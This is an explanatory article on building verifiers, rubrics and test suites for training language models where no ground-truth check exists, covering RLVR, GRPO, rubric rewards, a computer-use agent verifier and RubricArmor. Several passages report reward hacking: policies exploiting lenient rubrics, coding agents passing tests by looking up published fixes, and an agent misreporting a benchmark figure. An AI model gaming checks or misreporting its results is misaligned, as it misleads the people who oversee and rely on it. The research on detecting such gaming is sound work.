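# Building verifiers for tasks without ground-truth checks, and testing proxy rewards before relying on them

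## What is a verifier, and what is missing when a task has no ground-truth check?

In machine learning, a verifier is any procedure that takes a task and an output and returns a verdict or a score. Developers of large language models use verifiers to train the models and to decide which of their outputs to keep. Some tasks are easy to verify because the answer is already known and a few lines of code can compare the output with it. Most of what people want from these models, such as legal memos, treatment plans and well-built software, has no answer key, so developers have to build a substitute.

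### A sum and a dose

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. *Tulu 3* (2024), the training recipe for a family of language models, includes training on GSM8K with a simple verifier, a script that compares the final number in the model's response with the stored answer. If the numbers match, the script marks the response correct, whatever else it contains.

One question in the medical training set described in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is far too acidic) in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit, 40 milliequivalents per litre, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. A response of 780 therefore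 applies the formula correctly but gives more than five times the recommended dose. A script that looked for "150" would reject that response, but it would pass one that reached 150 through an error and never mentioned the danger. *Rubrics as Rewards* instead attaches seven weighted criteria to the question, including the formula, the safe dose, the reason for giving less than the formula's result, and the correct use of the patient's data. Such a list of weighted criteria for one task, each either met or not met, is called a rubric.

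The sum has a ground-truth check, meaning a verifier that settles whether the output does the task. The dose question has a reference answer and a rubric, but neither settles this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the rubric from the reference answer, so the rubric probably omits whatever that answer omits. A doctor who would start with a different but defensible dose fails one of the rubric's two most heavily weighted criteria. The dose question lacks a procedure for checking whether the output meets the goal, which is what the developer or user really wants from the output, whether or not anyone can measure it.

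A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a bad output that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of all bad outputs it accepts. A false negative is a good output that the verifier rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of all good outputs it rejects. Both errors can occur even with an answer key. On MATH, a set of competition problems, models often ignored the expected answer format, and *Tulu 3* reports that a script with three ways of locating the answer could raise scores by up to 10 points over a script with one. The stricter script had been marking correct answers wrong, which better parsing fixes. Better parsing doesn't help when the verifier checks the wrong thing, as a script that only looked for "150" would. A verifier is faithful when its verdicts depend on whether the output meets the goal, rather than on some narrower substitute.

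### How a verdict changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The model being trained or sampled from is called the policy.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the variant in which an automatic check supplies the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3*. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of outputs and developers fit a reward model to their choices. RLVR replaces that fitted model with a function $v(x,y)$, which returns a fixed reward if output $y$ correctly answers prompt $x$ and zero otherwise. Training maximises the average of

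$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right],$$

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. The team used roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics and half instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, and the GSM8K score of its smaller model (8 billion parameters) rose from 84.3 to 87.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains that suit RLVR as mathematics, code, formal logic, factual lookup and games, and counts the "absence of reward model error" as its key advantage. The list runs together some rather different things. A proof checker settles whether a proof is valid. A set of unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its results with expected ones) settles only whether the code passes those tests, and the guide itself concedes that a model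 may exploit weak ones.

Most current RLVR systems, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy produces a group of outputs, 16 of them in the training run that the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The verifier scores each one, and the algorithm converts the score $r_i$ into an advantage:

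$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training reinforces outputs with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one. If 4 of 16 outputs for the same prompt earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each of the four has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the other outputs for that prompt.

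Adding the same bonus to every output in a group is harmless because the subtraction removes it, but ranking the outputs in the wrong order is harmful. A verifier can look accurate over a whole dataset because it gives low scores on hard prompts and high scores on easy ones, yet still teach the policy nothing useful if it cannot correctly rank sixteen attempts at the same prompt. The formula also magnifies rare mistakes. If all sixteen outputs are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that output gets an advantage of about +3.9, more than double what a correct output earned in the example above. A lone false positive therefore has the largest effect on prompts that the policy cannot yet solve.

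When all or none of the outputs in a group succeed, every advantage is zero, and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the drift penalty still acts on the model. Developers often respond by adding a shaping signal, an extra or partial reward meant to guide learning before the policy can complete the task. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which studies how faithful model responses are to images, combines a right-or-wrong reward for the final answer with partial credit from a rubric, so two wrong answers can still get different scores. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, and later added one for keeping the reasoning in a single language. The language reward made the output more readable but slightly reduced performance. A policy can collect any such bonus without solving the task.

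A proxy reward is a computable score that training uses in place of the goal. The rubric score on the dose question is an example, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a score the "training-time proxy objective". Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection or training favours high scores on the proxy. Reward hacking is raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs.

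To detect reward hacking, a developer needs a reference measure, which is a more trusted and more expensive assessment, such as expert grading, that is kept out of training and used to check the proxy. Keeping it fully separate is hard. Gunjal and colleagues trained on model-written rubrics and tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a plain 1-to-10 rating. The test criteria were independent of the training rubrics, but the same language model, GPT-4o mini, supplied the training reward and graded the test. If GPT-4o mini overrates some style of answer, the policy could have learned to exploit that, and the test would have counted the result as progress.

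### Reward or acceptance test

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use the verifier as an acceptance test, keeping only the outputs that pass. A common form is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes several scientific successes from this kind of filtering. FunSearch proposes programs for open mathematical problems and keeps only what an executable evaluator confirms. AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices and accepts only algebraically valid results.

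A verifier's errors have different effects depending on whether it supplies the reward or serves as an acceptance test. When it supplies the reward, false positives reinforce bad behavior in the policy and false negatives suppress good behavior, and both effects carry over to prompts the verifier never scored. When it serves as an acceptance test, a wrongly accepted output reaches the user, while a wrongly rejected one usually requires no more than drawing another sample.

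In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that a filter mainly needs a low false-positive rate when there are plenty of candidates to choose from, while a reward for reinforcement learning needs to rank outputs consistently and spread its scores. If a judge gives every output the same low score, learning stalls, even if the scores are deserved. The team compared models as judges of whole software projects, using the projects' original test suites as an approximate ground truth. Its own Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked candidates clearly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro (a rank correlation of 0.55 against 0.42). But the projects Qwen scored 8 or higher did slightly worse on the real tests than those DeepSeek scored 8 or higher, averaging 0.595 against 0.611. That gap is small and rests on about 120 projects per judge, so it hardly shows that DeepSeek's model is the better filter,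 but Qwen's clear advantage in ranking gave it no advantage in filtering.

The two roles overlap in rejection sampling fine-tuning, where developers train a model on the outputs that passed the filter, so the model also learns from any outputs the filter passed by mistake.

### Three demands

The Qwen team wants a verifier to be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier produces its signal cheaply at the volume training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. A robust verifier's verdicts hold up across varied and adversarial inputs, and under optimisation pressure from a policy that keeps getting stronger. The team claims that most existing approaches meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of the user's intent. Model judges are cheap and can assess much more of that intent,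 but a stronger policy learns to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but having them read millions of outputs is too expensive.

This is a useful way to sort verifiers, but it rests on experience rather than measurement, and some of the ratings are generous. The team's own coding agents got past tests by looking up the published fix, so a verifier rated "relatively robust" can still be gamed. A judge's faithfulness depends on how well it knows the subject. Ding and colleagues cite the chemistry system ChemCrow, whose developers found that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. The rating for human experts holds when they read outputs one by one, but less clearly when they write criteria, which they do once per task and a machine can then apply any number of times.

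### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about verifiers rests on an old intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known recent statement of this idea. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei draws on such cases, and on deep learning's record on whatever researchers could measure, to propose "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be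 ranked by quality, not just marked right or wrong. The sum has the first four properties. People may not agree on what a good answer to the dose question is, and how closely the verdicts track quality depends on the rubric and whoever applies it.

Wei does not claim that the asymmetry holds for every task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet works may take years of study, even if proposing it took one sentence.

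The Qwen team argues that this relation is now reversing for coding agents (models that write and run software over many steps). Producing a complex candidate solution is now easier than reliably checking it. A specification for a whole project can require hundreds of tests, and each implementation has corner cases that no test suite written in advance anticipates. Even Wei's website example looks less simple, because the team found that a judge reading source code and screenshots misses broken forms, menus and page transitions. The team therefore built a judge that operates the page in a live browser.

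The evidence for a reversal is indirect, since the team does not directly compare the effort of writing with the effort of checking. The team also invokes Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. That rules out a perfect universal verifier, but it has no bearing on whether one particular program is easier to check than to write. Still, the core of the argument seems right, and it contradicts Wei less than it first appears to. His Instagram example compares a layperson's glance with years of human engineering. Once a model does the engineering in an afternoon, production takes far less effort, but a thorough check does not.

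Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Checking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and so is checking a short program with enough test cases. Building a verifier for a task without a ground-truth check is largely an attempt to do the same with less reliable aids. A developer can write a rubric that breaks success down into weighted criteria, or write a test suite before any solution exists to specify in code how a correct solution must behave. The developer can also give the output to a judge, with or without a rubric, and leave most decisions about what counts as success until the output exists.

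## How is success broken down into a rubric that can be scored?

To score an output with a rubric, someone first writes a list of criteria for one prompt and gives each criterion a weight. A judge, usually a language model, then marks each criterion as met or not met in the output, and a script combines the marks into one number. Writing good criteria is the hard part, but the way the marks are combined also affects what the policy learns.

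### From marks to a score

A criterion can describe something that a good output contains, in which case it gets a positive weight, or an error, in which case the weight is negative. Gunjal and colleagues reword each error as something to avoid and count it like any other criterion. That amounts to the following formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{positive, met}} w_j \;+\; \sum_{\text{negative, avoided}} |w_j|}{\sum_{j} |w_j|}$$

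Suppose a tenant asks a model to summarise a rental contract, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the monthly rent | +5 | met | met |
| States the notice period | +3 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| Describes a clause that is not in the contract | −4 | avoided | committed |
| **Score** | | 11/14 = 0.79 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

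Answer A leaves out the notice period but invents nothing. Answer B covers everything and also invents a clause. A scores higher only because the rubric's writer thought to include a criterion for invented clauses. Without that criterion, the total weight is 10, A scores 0.70 and B scores 1.00, so training would reinforce B despite its invented clause.

Under this formula, an empty answer scores 4/14, or 0.29, because it gets the 4 points for inventing nothing. GRPO's advantages would be the same if the formula subtracted 4 points for the error instead of adding 4 for its absence, because every answer to the prompt would score lower by the same amount. Dividing by the total weight doesn't change the advantages either, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Whether to subtract points and whether to divide by the total weight do matter when a developer accepts every output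 above a fixed score, because the threshold then has to mean the same thing on different prompts.

### Separate marks or one overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. Two OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, and each criterion is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (an error to avoid). The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO.

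They compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a script computes the weighted score. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the output alongside the whole rubric, including its labels, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall. The team found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret because a developer can see which criteria an output failed.

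The sodium bicarbonate question shows how a weighted rubric can be brittle. One possible answer recommends the safe dose of 150 milliequivalents and explains the danger of correcting too fast, but shows no calculation. Another shows the whole calculation but recommends all 780 milliequivalents. With the numerical weights that GPT-4o wrote into this rubric, the safe answer scores 10/23, or 0.43. The dangerous answer scores 11/23, or 0.48, if the judge overlooks that the criterion on showing the working also requires an adjusted dose. In training the team used different weights (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls), which put the safe answer ahead by only 0.49 to 0.45. A judge that gives one overall rating can treat the fivefold overdose as disqualifying, whatever else the answer gets right.

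Even the sign of a criterion is easy to get wrong. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical example, the pitfall criterion describes an error, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. In their science example, it describes avoiding an error. Both criteria have a weight of −1, even though meeting the criterion indicates a bad answer in the medical rubric and a good one in the science rubric.

The gain of up to 31% over a plain rating makes the rubric look more useful than it is, because the judge giving the plain rating had no reference answer and the rubrics contained much of one. A smaller experiment separates the two effects. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

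| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounted for roughly two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. The rubric added the other four points, which is still a useful gain. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as the reference answer alone. The team describes even that weakest rubric as significantly better than the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points, and what appears to be the same set-up varied by 1.3 points between two of their comparisons (35.9% and 37.2%).

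There is also some evidence from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions scored with an answer key instead of a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 7% over the plain rating on this test. Because it has an answer key, a policy cannot do well on it just by learning what the judge likes.

The weights contributed little. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the longer list helped. A negative criterion changes the ranking only if it describes an error that the policy makes, as in the rental example, where deleting it reversed the order. The team suspects that models are bad at predicting those errors, which may explain why removing the pitfalls didn't change the score. Pitfalls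 made up only about 13% of the medical criteria, and this shortage of criteria for errors becomes a weakness once a policy trains against the rubric.

Researchers took about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, paired each approved answer with a deliberately damaged version, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. Judges of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most. This is probably because checking whether a response mentions the risk of overcorrection requires less medical knowledge than deciding whether the response is good.

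### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench is the main example of experts writing the rubrics. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. The scores cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. Few developers can pay for that much expert time on every new task.

Having a model write rubrics from a reference answer costs much less than having physicians write them, and in the HealthBench experiment the model's rubrics trained the policy about as well. The reference answer supplied much of the expertise, so this result doesn't show that the model matched the physicians' knowledge. When models wrote rubrics from the prompt alone, the policy scored 34.2% with GPT-4o's rubrics and 32.4% with o3-mini's. Using one fixed list for every prompt, with items such as "the response is concise", worked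 less well than writing a rubric for each prompt, because the list missed whatever was specific to the question.

A model can also find criteria by comparing answers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods for this. One, called ChasingTail, turns the differences between several good answers into criteria. Another compares the policy's outputs with reference answers and updates the rubric during training. An advantage of comparison is that the criteria come from what real answers get right or wrong, but it can't reveal an error that all the answers share.

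Rubrics can also come from documents. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, derived them from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents held by the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. The judge has supporting material that the policy never gets, so it can check claims against more than its own memory. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained this way, earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics. It also improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the documents, including GSM8K and MATH. The benchmark result is more persuasive because those benchmarks have known answers.

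### What goes wrong when a model writes the rubric

Computer use agents, which are models that operate a browser by clicking and typing, are harder to grade than a medical answer a few paragraphs long. A single run can leave dozens of screenshots, any of which may show the one mistake that matters. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft Research built with the company Browserbase to grade such runs. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

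Many of the early rubrics contained criteria that nobody had asked for. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The model that wrote the rubric added points for ticket prices, a link to the event and links to the songs. An agent that had done what the user wanted scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Once the developers told the model to include only what the task required, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

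Overlapping criteria caused a different problem, because the agent could lose points several times for one error. In another task, the agent had to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the one with the longest surname. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer, and then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. If the net worth criterion requires the right person, the agent loses those points too, even though it did the lookup correctly. The Universal Verifier therefore scores each step on the information the agent had at that point, so the agent loses points for the surname but keeps them for the lookup.

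Overlap between criteria effectively changes their weights. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric, an answer that fails to consider overcorrection can lose points three times for the same mistake: for the dose, the justification and the pitfall. Nobody chose that combined penalty when setting the weights, though it may be reasonable for a dangerous answer.

The early versions also had one model write the rubric and score the run in a single step. The model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done, or lenient ones it could see the agent would pass. Rosset and colleagues fixed this by having the model write the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run. If it sees the run first, it can write a rubric that rewards a plausible but wrong approach.

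A rubric written in advance may include requirements that depend on facts nobody knows yet. The Universal Verifier handles these with conditional criteria, which count only if their condition is met. For example, one user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or to be told if there were no flights. The window-seat criterion was worth 4 of the 13 points, and the agent earned 1 of those 4. If there had been no flights, the criterion would have been dropped from both the score and the total, and the agent would have scored 9 out of 9.

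Other errors are impossible to list in advance. For example, one agent was asked only to compare shipping costs for a car part, but it added the part to the shopping cart. Someone writing a rubric for a price comparison wouldn't think to forbid that. So after scoring the rubric, the verifier separately checks the run for lasting changes the user didn't request.

### Effort and result

On the web, an agent can do everything right and still fail because a site is down or a product is out of stock. The Universal Verifier therefore gives separate verdicts on process and outcome. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task, calculated as the share of points earned on the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

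An agent that finds the right product, hits a login wall and reports the problem gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. A single score would either penalise the agent for something outside its control or reward it when the user got nothing. An agent that gives up after one failed attempt, picks the wrong product or claims something that the screenshots contradict loses process points as well.

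The outcome verdict involves a good deal of opinion. The developers assumed that most users would accept $6 for $5.95, or a table booked through a different website from the one they named, but not a warranty they never asked for. Those assumptions seem sensible, but the verifier applies them to everyone, including users who would disagree.

Both verdicts depend on finding the right evidence. The verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then examines the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls to a language model. The verifier also scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and actions alone and once with the screenshots, and looks closely at any disagreement. In one case, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page on its screen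 showed 2.8%.

### How far people agree with it

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench, a set of agent runs that people had labelled for both process and outcome. Microsoft's own annotators labelled 140 runs. Outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two people on each run. The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

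$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table compares the outcome verdicts with those of two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. Figures before the slash are for the in-house runs, and those after it are for the outside runs.

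| Verifier and model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

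The Universal Verifier has a reported false-positive rate of 1–8%, against at least 22% for WebJudge and 45% for WebVoyager. The two earlier judges were running on the older models they shipped with. When they run on GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier, their false-positive rates fall to between 7% and 28%. The Universal Verifier still has the lowest rate and by far the best kappa, so its design clearly helps.

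Other tests by Rosset and colleagues suggest that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from both its design and its model, although they credit only the design. A good rubric did not stop a weak model from accepting bad work. When they ran the whole verifier on GPT-4o, its false-positive rate on the in-house runs rose to 36%, not far below WebVoyager's 45% with the same model. Its kappa was still much better than WebVoyager's, at 0.53 against 0.31.

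The claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other needs more caution. The outside annotators labelled each run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons, and the kappa of 0.58 uses the later labels. With the earlier labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.57. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure after the verifier had reported a failure. Some of these changes corrected real mistakes, as when one annotator had accepted an agent's answer for the cheapest used Porsche until the verifier identified a cheaper one in the same search results. But a detailed explanation can also persuade people to change a label that was right, and the data can't distinguish those changes from corrections. The in-house labels have a different weakness, because the developers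 used those runs to improve the verifier.

The false-positive rate is low despite this problem, at 5% on the earlier labels. However, the false-negative rate was 62% on those labels, compared with 31% on the later ones. A high false-negative rate is a much bigger problem for a reward than for a filter. Rosset and colleagues did not train an agent against the verifier, so their results only cover runs from policies that had not been optimised to fool it.

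Human labels also contain errors. One of the team's experts re-examined 30 runs that annotators of an older benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had marked as successful, and rejected 8 of them. The Universal Verifier also lowers scores on public benchmarks. WebVoyager's own judge marks a GPT-5 agent as successful on 90.6% of tasks, while the Universal Verifier marks it as successful on 71.0%. The gap is probably due partly to the old judge passing failed runs and partly to the new verifier rejecting good ones.

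### Can an agent build the verifier?

The first author, Corby Rosset, needed three weeks and 32 experiments to bring the verifier's kappa on the in-house runs to about 0.7. The team then gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. They removed about 2,000 lines of prompts but left the code in place and gave the agent the general design principles. They told it to raise kappa without raising the false-positive rate, and the system automatically undid any change that broke this rule. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the prompts.

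After about a day, or 5% of the time Rosset had spent, the agent's verifier levelled off at a kappa of around 0.55. Rosset and colleagues put this at roughly 70% of expert quality, though 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7. The agent mostly made small repairs, such as adjusting a threshold or tightening the wording after a particular failure. From similar failures, Rosset had drawn the general rule that the verifier should separate trivial faults from critical ones, and rules like this produced the largest gains. The agent also started with principles that Rosset had spent three weeks discovering.

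The agent found further improvements when it started from the finished verifier. The most useful change was to show the rubric score to the model deciding the outcome. If the score was 95% or more, that model had to name a specific critical problem before declaring failure. Some of the measured gain may be luck. Kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical prompts, because the generated rubrics differed somewhat each time.

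### Attacking a rubric before training

The invented Eventbrite criteria made a rubric too strict. A rubric can also be too lenient, and the policy will then learn to exploit whatever the rubric doesn't cover. RubricArmor, a method Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, checks for these gaps before training starts.

In their simplest example, a model-written rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

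RubricArmor finds such gaps by trying to exploit them. An attacker model is given the prompt and the rubric, writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task badly, and describes the defect it planted. A judge scores the answer against the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, another model, which is not given the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious. If so, a repair model revises the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model confirms that the valid criteria are still intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

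The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer is known to be better. A rubric counts as correct when it scores the better answer higher, and a tie earns half credit. Rubrics that a model wrote straight from the prompt averaged 70.11%, but on one set of hard reasoning problems they scored 53.69%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. ChasingTail, the best of the other methods, averaged 73.97%, and RubricArmor averaged 77.09%. The number of criteria hardly changed (on one group of tests it went from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric), so the improvement came from better criteria.

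The attacker has to write an actual answer. When it only described possible defects, the average fell to 71.69%, and on two of the nine sets the repaired rubrics did worse than the originals. The repair model probably added requirements for problems that weren't real, reintroducing the kind of unrequested criteria that Rosset and colleagues had to remove. When the attacker wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate flaw, the average was 72.80%.

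The gain depends a lot on which model writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks behind the nine sets, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 62.10% to 73.63%, while GLM-5.1 rose only from 85.40% to 86.29%.

Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics to train three small Qwen models (3 to 7 billion parameters) with GRPO on 2,000 real user queries. They measured each model on five scores from general chat benchmarks, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and score. For the smallest model, RubricArmor's rubrics raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.62% to 24.34%, while ChasingTail's raised it to 22.84%. ChasingTail won the other two combinations by small margins, both on scores that don't correct for length or style. That fits the idea that its rubrics left more room to gain points through longer or more heavily formatted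 answers.

This is indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the team did not measure how often the trained policies exploited the repaired rubrics. They tested the policies on 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. RubricArmor had the highest average for all three models, beating the next best method by 0.6 to 1.5 points. The grader, GPT-4.1, was not fully independent, since GPT-4.1 mini had supplied the training reward.

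RubricArmor uses the same model to attack the rubric, judge its defects and repair it, so an error that the model cannot recognise will get past all three steps. It also counts an attack as successful only if the bad answer earns full marks, whereas under GRPO a bad answer only has to beat the other answers in its group. If a bad answer scores 0.9 while the honest attempts score 0.8, RubricArmor will find nothing to repair, but training will reinforce the bad answer.

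## How can a test suite be written before there is a solution to test?

When the output is a program, unit tests can replace much of the judging that a rubric requires, but someone has to supply the expected results. For example, a function that merges overlapping intervals should turn [1,4], [3,6] and [8,9] into [1,6] and [8,9]. This case is small enough to work out by hand, but the natural way to get expected results for large or complicated cases is to run a correct program, and nobody has one yet. Software engineers call a source of expected results an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

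The expected results in a test have to come from somewhere other than the code under test. If a model writes tests from finished code that has a bug, the tests record the buggy result as the expected one, and the code passes. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "circularity of error".

### Examples, properties and relations

The simplest source of tests is the specification, which often contains a few examples. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a bug report for SymPy, a mathematics library, about a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. According to the bug report, the fifth roots of 289 modulo 17 should include 0, but the function leaves it out. That expected result could be used as a test before anyone had fixed the bug. But specifications rarely contain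 many examples, and the ones they do contain tend to avoid awkward cases. An example of merging the overlapping intervals [1,4] and [3,6] doesn't settle whether [1,3] and [3,5], which only touch, should become [1,5], so someone has to decide that and write it down.

A property-based test needs no expected output. It checks something that must be true of every correct output, so a program can generate hundreds of random inputs and apply the same check to each result. For the interval function, checking that the output is sorted and its intervals are disjoint (no two share a point) is not enough, because a function that always returns an empty list would pass on every input. The test must also check that the output covers exactly the same points as the input. The function that always returns an empty list then fails, and so does one that returns [1,9] for the example above, because [1,9] contains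 7 and none of the input intervals do.

The test can check coverage without merging any intervals. It collects every endpoint in the input and the output, adds a point halfway between each neighbouring pair, and confirms that each of these points lies in some input interval exactly when it lies in some output interval. If intervals include their endpoints, the properties together allow only one answer for any input, and [1,3] and [3,5] must be merged because they share the point 3. Few tasks have checkable properties that leave only one answer. A summary should be shorter than the original, for example, but checking its length rules out very few bad summaries.

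A metamorphic test runs the program on two related inputs and compares the outputs. Shuffling the intervals shouldn't change the result, and adding 10 to every endpoint should shift the result by 10. These relations are most useful when nobody knows what any single output should be. The shortest route across a large road network may take too much computation to find independently, but adding a road should never make it longer. However, a program can be consistently wrong and still pass. The function that always returns an empty list satisfies both interval relations, and so does one that returns a single interval from the smallest start to the largest end.

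### Agreement among programs

If the specification offers no useful example or property, a developer can ask a model for many programs and many guesses at the expected results, and see which of them fit together. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, developed an early version of this idea at Microsoft. For each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, a model wrote 100 programs and, from a separate prompt, up to 500 tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group as

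$$\text{score} = (\text{programs in the group}) \times (\text{tests they pass})$$

and returns a program from the group with the highest score.

One exercise asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. In the largest group, 61 programs passed the same 218 tests. Another 30 programs passed 226 tests but mishandled numbers equal to the threshold. Counting only the tests would have picked the second group, but CodeT chooses the first, correct group because its score is 13,298 (61 × 218), compared with 6,780 (30 × 226) for the second.

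With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a program drawn at random was correct 47.0% of the time. Grouping programs by their outputs and choosing from the largest group raised this to 55.1%, and CodeT raised it to 65.8%, so the generated tests improved accuracy beyond what a majority vote achieved. On the much harder CodeContests problems, CodeT raised the success rate from 0.7% to only 2.1%.

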